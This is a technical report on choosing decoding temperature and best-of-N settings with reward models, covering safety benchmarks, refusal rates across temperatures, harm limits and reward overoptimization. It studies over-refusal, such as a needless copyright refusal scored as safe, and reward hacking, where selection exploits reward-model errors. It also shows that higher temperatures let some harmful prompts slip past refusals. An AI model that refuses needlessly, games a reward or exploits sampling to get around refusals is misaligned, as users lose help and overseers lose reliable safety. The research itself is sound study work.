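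The weight that a single reward score gives to safety depends on the reward model's training data, and a developer can't tell that weight from the score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on different preference data. Their best version scored 81.1% on safety when trained on one set of comparisons and 88.0% when trained on another. Two reward models could therefore rank a cautious and a permissive setting in opposite orders even if both judged ordinary answers well.

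### How reward models do on safety tests

A useful safety test has to check whether a reward model favors unsafe answers or needless refusals. The original *RewardBench* (2024) does this with prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to reveal exaggerated caution. The reward model has to score a refusal above an answer when a model should refuse the prompt, and an answer above a refusal when the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words. *RM-Bench* (2024) divides its safety prompts the same way.

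The README of *RewardBench* includes a sample result that shows why it matters to test a reward model on both dangerous and harmless requests. The model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost from the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University, preferred the refusal on 100% of the prompts it should refuse, but preferred the answer on only 28.4% of the harmless ones. These results make sense because it is a cost model, trained to score how harmful a response is while a companion model scores helpfulness, and few responses are less harmful than a refusal. It also did little better than guessing on the benchmark's two sets of easy chat comparisons, getting 50% of one and 57% of the other right. It isn't typical of general reward models, but a developer who tested it only on dangerous requests would see only its perfect score.

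RewardBench 2 can't show whether a reward model would favour a decoding setting that makes a language model refuse too often. Each of its 450 safety prompts comes with one response that correctly declines the request and three that comply. The best 21 models scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on these prompts. These are good results for recognising when to refuse, but a scorer that always preferred refusals would get 100%.

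A few of its answers are also doubtful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items. In one, the prompt asks for a Game of Thrones episode script. The "correct" response refuses on copyright grounds, while a rejected one writes a short piece of fan fiction, so a needless refusal counts as the safe choice. Six items in 450 hardly change the scores, however.

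The reliability of reward models is a larger concern. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether these models' preferences hold up when the inputs change, and found nearly all of the models fragile on safety, more visibly on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. None of these benchmarks compares responses that one language model wrote under different settings. Changing the temperature changes the wording of responses, so a reward model that does well on a fixed set of responses may not do well at comparing settings.

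### How refusals change with temperature and seed

Studies that directly count refusals show how much decoding settings matter. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

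| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The label changes at temperature 0 come from small numerical differences between runs and from the judge. For Qwen 2.5, the judge gave different labels to identical text in at least 9 of the 81 changes. Many of the other changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal.

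A less stable setting isn't necessarily less safe. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, and Larsen suggested that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. A model that complies with a request under greedy decoding may also sometimes refuse it at a higher temperature. The number of changed labels could therefore rise while the rate of harmful responses falls, so a developer needs to measure that rate directly.

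An overall compliance rate also combines harms of different severity. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, the model complied with 46% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, while all 15 prompts about self-harm got stable labels. Even if the model refused every other request, the copyright prompts would bring the overall compliance rate to nearly 6%. One setting could therefore look much more dangerous than another because it reproduces more song lyrics, so serious harms should be counted separately.

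*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested higher temperatures and included harmless prompts. It ran seven models on 1,300 prompts they should refuse and 1,350 they should answer, with ten seeds at each temperature above zero. Three safety classifiers decided by majority vote which responses were refusals. The table shows results for the largest part of the test, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Incoherent responses count as failures for both harmful and harmless prompts.

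| Model | Harmful refused (%), greedy | Harmful refused (%), temperature 2.0 | Harmless answered (%), greedy | Harmless answered (%), temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 73.2 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 | 83.9 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3 | 78.7 | 91.9 | 84.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0 | 78.6 | 88.3 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9 | 75.7 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
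| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 71.9 | 94.2 | 93.0 |

All seven models refused fewer harmful prompts at temperature 2.0, by 1.2 to 9.6 points. Five of them also answered slightly more harmless prompts, so an average over mostly harmless requests could favour the higher temperature. Qwen3.8-27B did worse on both harmful and harmless prompts, partly because up to 7% of its responses were incoherent.

Few people use a temperature of 2.0, and the effect is smaller at ordinary temperatures. Of the WildJailbreak prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, it refused 94.0 to 98.5% at temperature 1.0, compared with 84.0 to 94.9% at 2.0. But sampling one response per prompt understates the risk for a service that receives similar requests many times. With ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, 3 to 17% of the prompts a model had refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent response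 that wasn't a refusal. Some of those prompts were harmless, so not every such response was a failure.

Because a response that isn't a refusal may still be safe, Howard and colleagues also counted harmful responses to prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, between 0.7% and 1.4% were harmful. With the 6-point penalty from the first example, a rate of 1% would lower the average reward score by 0.06.

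The way refusals are counted can distort the comparison. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, the share of responses with a standard refusal opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at 2.0. The share that refused in any form fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, so a search for stock phrases would have made the effect of temperature look about eight times as large. The classifiers were also imperfect, matching the majority view of three human readers on 45 of 50 responses. They labeled the other five as refusals when most of the readers did not.

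Results also varied more between seeds than expected. For Qwen3.5-9B on WildJailbreak at temperature 2.0, the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across seeds. With 957 prompts and independent random draws, it should have been 0.8 points at most. Perhaps each run used the same seed for every prompt, so that many responses received the same random draws and shifted together. Giving each response its own seed should make the estimate steadier for the same number of responses.

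### Choosing under a limit on harm

A sounder design uses reward scores only to choose among settings that have already passed a safety test. If $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward score of setting *s* on ordinary prompts, *H(s)* its rate of harmful responses and *F(s)* its rate of failure on harmless-looking prompts, the rule is

$$\text{maximise } \bar r(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(s) \le h \ \text{ and } \ F(s) \le f$$

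The developer sets the limits *h* and *f* before seeing any results. *F* counts needless refusals and also responses too garbled to use.

Both limits are necessary. When Howard and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2.0 with its default top-p of 0.9, their detector marked 99.97% of the responses as degenerate, and they switched to another truncation rule. Gibberish is harmless, so that setting would pass almost any limit on harmful responses, as would a setting that made the model refuse everything. The limit on *F* rules out both settings.

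Measuring *H* on harmful requests also takes fewer responses than waiting for harmful responses to appear in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and a setting gives harmful responses to 5% of those. Harmful responses to such requests would then be 0.01% of all responses. Detecting them would take tens of thousands of ordinary responses, but a few hundred responses to harmful requests would be enough to detect the 5% rate. The developer still needs some ordinary prompts in the test, since a model can also respond harmfully to harmless requests.

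Howard and colleagues didn't collect reward scores, so their results can be used to test only the filter part of the rule. They also counted refusals of harmful prompts instead of harmful responses. Suppose the filter allows a setting to fall at most 2 points below greedy decoding on either measure. On WildJailbreak, temperature 2.0 passes for Gemma-4-E2B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B and fails for the other four models. On two smaller sets of prompts, Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.7 and 4.8 points, so temperature 2.0 fails for Llama there. It passes on all three sets only for the two Gemma models.

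The limit gave different results for different models, and a general rule such as "never go above 1.0" would have been too strict for some of them. But Llama's result depended on the prompts, so a developer should use several sets and require a setting to pass on each. In this trial, the limit on harmless prompts excluded no models beyond those the other limit excluded. It would matter more for a setting that made a model overcautious.

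A setting that is too harmful can pass the test by chance. If ten settings are each slightly too harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer may then choose that setting because of its high reward score. To reduce this risk, the developer can require the upper end of the estimated range for *H* to be below the limit, and test the chosen setting again on held-out prompts.

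An automatic classifier makes this testing practical but adds false alarms. If it catches every harmful response but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 1.1% and 1.5% of responses from two settings with true harm rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. People should read the flagged responses (about 11 to 15 per thousand in this example) and a sample of the rest to see what the classifier misses.

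A fixed limit on the rate of harmful responses rejects a setting just over it, even if that setting is much more helpful than one just under it. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for each harmful response, but then someone has to choose the penalty. For a rise in harm from 0.1% to 0.5% to cancel a 0.1-point gain in average reward, the penalty would have to be 25 points per harmful response. Most people will find it easier to agree on a maximum rate of harm than on such a penalty, and a maximum doesn't let small improvements in style make up for more harm.

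The limit protects only people who use the model under the chosen setting, since anyone running an open-weight model can change its decoding parameters. It may also rule out every setting, because even under greedy decoding, the seven models failed to refuse 12% to 26% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. If a developer finds that rate unacceptable, changing the temperature is unlikely to help enough, and the model needs further safety training or a separate filter.

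## Choosing a temperature when the best of several responses is kept

The rankings so far apply when each user gets the first response the model generates. Under best-of-N, each user instead gets the highest-scoring of N responses. The best temperature then depends on how good that top response is, which depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average.

Suppose a model's reward scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution. At a low temperature they have a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.30. At a high temperature the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.60. The expected top score among N responses is

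$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and $a_N$ the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws.

| Responses per prompt | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.35 |

The low temperature wins with one response, but the high temperature is already slightly ahead with two.

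The gain from keeping the best response depends only on how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If scores vary only because some prompts are easier than others, drawing more responses to each prompt does not help. In the invented example from the start, with three settings and four prompts, keeping the better of the two responses to each prompt raises the average score to 1.00 for A, 1.28 for B and 0.90 for C. C, which has a temperature of 1.2, gains the most because its responses to the same prompt differ the most. Its average is still the lowest, but the gap to A shrinks from 0.35 to 0.10.

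Real scores aren't exactly normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) plots a large reward model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, so the formula above would probably overstate the top scores.

A developer can avoid the formula by generating a pool of responses to each prompt and averaging the top score over every possible group of N. If three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the possible pairs have top scores of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.1, so the estimated best-of-2 score is 0.9. A pool of 16 responses gives an estimate for every N up to 16. Testing ten settings on 500 prompts with pools of this size requires 80,000 responses, four times as many as in the earlier calculation for single responses.

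### The temperature that suited Llama 2

To get good training examples for Llama 2-Chat, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta used a reward model to pick the best response to each prompt, then trained the next version of the model on those picks. In *LLAMA 2*, they drew up to 100 responses per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest reward score.

For the version already trained on human feedback, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 responses. The best temperature also changed during training, so they advised readjusting it for each new version. Training on human feedback probably makes a model's responses more alike, and a higher temperature restores some of the variety that best-of-N needs. TURN, the entropy method described earlier, similarly adds 0.1 to its chosen temperature for best-of-N. These temperatures were chosen for best-of-N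 and may not suit an ordinary chatbot, which shows users a single response.

Touvron and colleagues knew that their reward models' scores might be overstating the quality of the responses, so they checked with a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was smaller than with their own reward models, though the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. By reading responses, they also noticed that the third version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, although the model was improving overall. None of these checks compared temperatures, so they don't show whether people would also have preferred the responses picked at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

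### How much of the gain is real

Picking the response with the highest score favours both good responses and ones the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of the gain is easy to calculate:

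$$\text{gain in quality} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of true quality among responses to a prompt, and $\sigma_e$ is that of the reward model's error.

This can reverse the result for best-of-16. Suppose the errors average zero at both temperatures. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.24 and error 0.18 at the low temperature, they combine to give the 0.30 in the example, and 64% of the gain is real. If the standard deviations are 0.36 for quality and 0.48 for error at the high temperature, they combine to give 0.60, and 36% of the gain is real.

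| Best-of-16 | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Expected top reward score | 1.53 | 1.91 |
| True quality of that response | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The high temperature leads by 0.38 in reward score but trails by 0.11 in quality. It increases the variation in quality, but it increases the variation in the reward model's errors even more. If half of the variation in reward score reflected quality at both temperatures, the high temperature would lead in quality too, by 1.38 to 1.26. No experiment seems to have measured how this share changes with temperature, so a developer can't assume that a higher best-of-N score means better responses.

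### When more selection makes responses worse

Under the assumptions in that example, a larger N always improves quality, but quality rises less than the score. In practice, a larger N can also lower quality, which researchers call overoptimization. Most later work on it builds on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

Measuring the effect with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so the researchers replaced human readers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of training responses, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used the smaller models to pick responses and scored those picks with the gold model.

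As N grew, the gold score of the picks first rose and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept climbing. The gold curve fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where R is the gain in gold score, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the picked responses and ordinary ones, the measure that TempQuant used to compare two models. α reflects how quickly selection pays off at first, and β how quickly errors take over. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using runs with N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

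The table uses invented values to show the shape, with α at 1 in both cases.

| N | KL (nats) | Gain, better reward model (β = 0.2) | Gain, worse reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 0.07 |

With the worse reward model, quality peaks when N is about 12, and nearly all of the gain is lost at 1,000. With the better reward model, quality is still rising slightly at 1,000, but best-of-16 already gives about four fifths of the possible gain.

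In the real experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat guessing. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. A high sampling temperature might cause the same problem at a smaller N, since it also produces unusual text.

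The gold reward model is the main limitation of these experiments. It has the same architecture as the models it evaluated, and the results don't show where its scores differ from human judgments. Another limitation is that the language models were from the GPT-3 generation.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters picked from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The largest gain at any N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but a curve that rose in proportion to M fitted far worse. A developer therefore can't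 expect a somewhat larger preference dataset to make a much larger N safe.

### How far best-of-N moves the output

The KL values in the table come from a standard formula for best-of-N:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

To derive it, rank all the responses the model could write to a prompt by reward score, and let *u* be a response's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N falls near *u* with density $N u^{N-1}$, which for N = 16 is 16 at the very top and almost zero in the lower half. KL is the average logarithm of that density over the picked responses. The average of log *u* is −1/N, so

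$$\log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Earlier papers treated this as the exact divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that it was later proved to be an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, but ties are common when the model repeats itself. Under greedy decoding, for example, all 16 responses are normally identical, so best-of-16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

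The bound is the same at every sampling temperature because it compares the picked responses with ordinary ones at that temperature. A developer therefore can't use it to determine which temperature is riskier or to distinguish a useful shift from a harmful one.

### Finding the right N

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-N and some related methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as N increases or has a single turning point. HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak, therefore can't get stuck on a smaller one.

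1. Collect responses that have both an ordinary reward score and a more trustworthy score, for example from a much larger reward model.
2. Convert the ordinary scores to positions *u* between 0 and 1.
3. Use the density $N u^{N-1}$ to calculate the average trustworthy score of the picked response for any N.
4. Find the N at which that average stops rising.

Suppose true quality at position *u* is $u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{20}$. It rises to 0.84 at about the 89th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the very top, where the reward model's worst mistakes are. The average quality of the pick is then

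$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N}{2(N+20)}$$

which is 0.48 for one response, 0.72 for four, 0.75 for eight, 0.72 for sixteen and 0.57 for a hundred. The best N is 8.

The calibration happens only once for each sampling temperature, but its result depends on the accuracy of the trustworthy score. If both scorers overrate long answers, HedgeTune will return an N that is too large. Changing the temperature requires a new calibration because it changes which responses rank highest.

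Best-of-N, one of the simplest methods, may be good enough here. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) showed that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be when the goal is a high win rate and the reward model usually orders pairs of typical responses correctly. Earlier theory had suggested that best-of-N uses its samples less efficiently than more complicated methods, but they showed that this depends on the goal. A large N can still do harm, so they propose a variant that limits the harm by penalising responses that are too unlikely under the original model.

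Suppose 1% of responses contain a fault that makes the reward model score them above every response without it. A faulty response is then kept whenever at least one is sampled, which has a 15% chance of happening with 16 responses and a 63% chance with 100. If a higher temperature raises the fault rate to 3%, the chance with 16 responses rises to 39%.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In Howard and colleagues' tests, ten responses to a prompt the model had refused under greedy decoding sometimes included one that wasn't a refusal. Best-of-10 would return that response whenever the reward model scored it above the other nine, so a developer should run the safety test on the responses that best-of-10 picks rather than on single responses.

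### Softer selection and its own temperature

Best-of-N always takes the top score, however small its lead. Soft best-of-N picks at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. The probability of returning response *i*, with reward score $r_i$, is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

This is the softmax used for choosing tokens, with reward scores in place of raw token scores. Here λ is the selection temperature, though some papers give its inverse instead. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and at very high values the choice barely depends on the scores.

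Selection temperature is easily confused with sampling temperature, the decoding parameter. Sampling temperature affects every token as the model writes, while selection temperature affects only which finished response is chosen. A developer could sensibly combine a high sampling temperature, to get varied responses, with a moderate selection temperature, to avoid trusting the scores too much.

Soft selection moves the output less. For reward scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that the divergence is at most

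$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}$$

With 16 responses and a selection temperature of 1, this is 0.90 nats, about half the bound for ordinary best-of-16. They also found that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the effect on 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. They made the reward model's scores correct except for the top few per cent of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With errors in only the top 5%, a well-chosen selection temperature improved average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs. Soft selection again reached peak quality without the later decline. In runs where higher scores from the small model always went with lower quality,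 ignoring the scores worked best.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, worked out when a best selection temperature exists. They used a simplified problem in which a model guesses a number and a judge scores each guess by its distance from what the judge believes is the answer. When the judge's belief is far enough off, there is a best number of guesses, and more guesses make the result worse. For a given number *k* of guesses, the best selection temperature is proportional to

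$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right) C$$

where C grows with the judge's error. Going from 4 guesses to 16 raises it by 75%. The formula is an approximation for fairly high selection temperatures, but the direction makes sense: with more candidates the top score is more likely to be a mistake, so the choice should be less strict.

A similar pattern appeared when Llama 3 8B answered school mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers. There was a best selection temperature, and it was lower when the judge had a more detailed prompt that improved its scoring. With a much stronger judge that checked each step of the reasoning, errors kept falling almost steadily as the number of answers increased. These experiments used tasks with known answers, so the best temperature for letters or stories could be quite different.

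### Calibrating the language model's weight as well

Soft selection treats all the candidates as equally plausible before it looks at their scores. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a paper from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory MERL, add the language model's own confidence to the choice. Each candidate *y* gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{(a-1)\log p(y) + b\,r(y)}$$

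where *p(y)* is the probability the model gave to the whole response and *r(y)* its reward score. Setting *a* above 1 favours responses the model considered likely, somewhat as a lower sampling temperature would. The two aren't the same, because sampling temperature rescales the choice of each token separately. The weight *b* works like the inverse of a selection temperature. By this account HedgeTune is essentially the special case in which *a* stays at 1 and *b* can't be negative.

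The method sets both weights using about 200 examples with known answers. In one test, a model that reads images answered multiple-choice science questions, and an artificial reward model gave its high score to the right answer at a rate the researchers controlled. Without a reward model, ordinary sampling got 63.4% right and greedy decoding 66.1%. The calibrated method relied on the reward model when it was accurate, and more on the language model when the reward model was mediocre. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, its weight *b* became negative, so a high score counted against an answer.

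In a second test, on school mathematics, four small language models scored one another's answers. Calibration clearly helped the three weaker models but hardly changed the results for the strongest, which already got 81.5% right. Many developers can afford 200 trusted labels, but both tests had answer keys. For open-ended prompts, people would have to provide the labels, and their judgments are noisier, so 200 might not be enough.

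### Choosing once or choosing on every prompt

Overoptimization is less of a danger when a reward model chooses a decoding setting than when it chooses responses. Suppose a developer compares 12 settings, such as four temperatures with three values of top-p. The reward model may score tens of thousands of responses, but the developer keeps only the identity of the winner, which carries at most

$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

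of information. Best-of-16 uses up to 4 bits on every request, or up to 4,000 bits over a thousand requests. Each request is a new chance to pick a response because of an error in its score.

Aouad and colleagues prove a limit that helps compare the two. If a quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a selection that uses K nats can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit also applies to the reward model's errors. If the error on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.5, best-of-16, which uses up to 1.84 nats, could pick responses that are overrated by as much as 0.96 points on average. When choosing among 12 settings, the developer compares averages. With 2,000 responses per setting and independent errors, the error in each average has a standard deviation of only 0.011. The choice uses up to 2.48 nats, so the winner's average could be inflated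 by at most 0.025 points.

This prevents one lucky score among 2,000 from deciding the ranking. The language model also doesn't learn to exploit the reward model, because the selection doesn't retrain the language model.

Choosing among only a few settings doesn't protect against an error that affects all of a setting's responses. If length bias or a bias toward bold text shifts the settings' average scores by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner could be overrated by up to 0.22 points, and using more prompts won't reduce that. A single bit of selection is enough to pick the wrong one of two settings. Limiting the choice also doesn't undo the effects of earlier training against the same reward model.

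The protection also weakens as the number of choices grows. Choosing a temperature separately for each of ten kinds of prompt uses up to 36 bits. The AdaptiveDecoder goes much further because its training used reward scores from thousands of prompts, although it can only change the temperature.

A developer who chooses a sampling temperature by its best-of-N score makes only one choice, but the average scores being compared are already inflated because the highest-scoring response is kept on every prompt. In the example with quality and error, best-of-16 overrated the high temperature by 0.68 points and the low one by only 0.19. Testing more prompts would measure this difference more precisely but would not reduce it.

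The developer therefore needs a different judge to compare the temperatures. One reward model can pick the best response at each of two temperatures, and people, or a second reward model trained on different data, can then compare the two picks without knowing which temperature produced which. If no independent judge is available, it is safer to keep N small and the temperature close to the best one for single responses, since both limit how often an extreme error reaches the user.

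## How many prompts it takes to tell two settings apart

Even an unbiased reward model can rank two settings in the wrong order, because scores vary by chance and settings often differ by less than that variation. The smallest gap a developer can detect depends on the number of prompts and on whether both settings are tested on the same ones.

### Why both settings need the same prompts

The training loss doesn't fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's, and these differences in level cancel only when both settings answer the same prompts. A reward model might score emails around 1 and code around −1 even if the emails are no better. Suppose settings A and B behave identically, but A answers 60 email requests and 40 coding requests while B answers 40 and 60. A would average about 0.2 and B about −0.2, so A would look about 0.4 points better. Using ten times as many prompts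 in the same proportions wouldn't shrink this false gap.

A developer can accidentally compare two settings on different prompts, for example by reusing last month's scores for one of them. This also happens when a script discards responses that reached the length limit. One setting may reach the limit more often on long coding tasks, so its average covers fewer of those tasks.

### The error of a paired comparison

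For each prompt, take A's average score minus B's and call the result $d_i$. The measured gap between the settings is the mean of these differences. If the prompts are independent and the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the sum of *n* differences has a variance of $ns^2$. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $s^2/n$, so the standard error of the gap is

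$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the invented table from the start of the report, pairing the scores by prompt cuts the standard error by more than half. B's lead over A was −0.1 on the factual question, 0.5 on the email, 0.8 on the poem and −0.2 on the bug. These average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the standard error is 0.24. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.67, because the differences between an easy question and a hard poem would count as noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation wherever possible, since even unrelated models tend to do well and badly on the same questions.

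With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the per-prompt reward differences, the standard error is 0.054. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 0.11, so a true gap of 0.05 would usually go undetected. Such a gap is small anyway, since a response that scores 0.05 higher than another is preferred only about 51% of the time.

Shrinking the margin to 0.05 takes about 2,200 prompts. Even then, a developer would detect a true gap of 0.05 only half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts that detects a gap δ 80% of the time:

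$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table uses a standard deviation of 1.2 throughout.

| True gap | Preference for a single pair | Prompts for a 95% margin of that size | Prompts to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| 0.10 | 52% | 550 | 1,100 |
| 0.20 | 55% | 140 | 280 |
| 0.50 | 62% | 22 | 45 |

Halving the gap in average reward between two settings quadruples the number of prompts needed to tell them apart. A few dozen prompts are enough to reject a terrible setting, but choosing between temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8 may take thousands.

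These figures assume independent prompts. Fifty templates with ten variations each provide less information than 500 unrelated requests. When Miller allowed for related questions in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Treating each group of related prompts as one unit corrects for this dependence. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

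### More responses or more prompts

Drawing several responses to each prompt reduces only part of the noise. Let ω² be the variance of the true difference between the settings from prompt to prompt, and let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the variances of the scores when each setting answers the same prompt repeatedly. With *K* responses per prompt at each setting, the variance of the per-prompt differences is

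$$s^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}$$

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks the second term but not ω². If ω² is 0.64 and each setting's own variance is 1.6, four responses per prompt give the standard deviation of 1.2 used above.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt at each setting | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.088 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 500 | 16 | 0.041 |
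| 500 | Unlimited | 0.036 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.044 |

Going from one response per prompt to four reduces the error a lot, but going from four to sixteen quadruples the work for a much smaller gain. The last row has a smaller error than the second with the same number of responses in total, so new prompts are a better use of computing time if the developer has them. When good prompts are scarcer than computing time, as they often are, extra responses are worthwhile.

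*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise from sampled answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging the answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Two settings of one model probably resemble each other more than two models do, so averaging may help even more when comparing settings.

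The responses to one prompt still count as one observation. A developer who treats four responses to each of 500 prompts as 2,000 independent results would get a standard error of 0.044 in this example, instead of the correct 0.054.

Greedy decoding isn't easier to evaluate on few prompts, even though it has almost no response noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

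### Winning by luck

Comparing many settings creates another problem. Suppose 12 settings are equally good and each average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.63 on average, so the winning setting will look

$$1.63 \times 0.05 \approx 0.08$$

points better than it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the multiplier as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With the same errors, trying 16 settings would therefore inflate the winner's score by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for 4 settings. Neighbouring temperatures may share some of their errors, which would make the inflation smaller.

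If the settings differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and the earlier formula for best-of-N applies too. When true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across settings, half of the winner's lead over the average setting is real.

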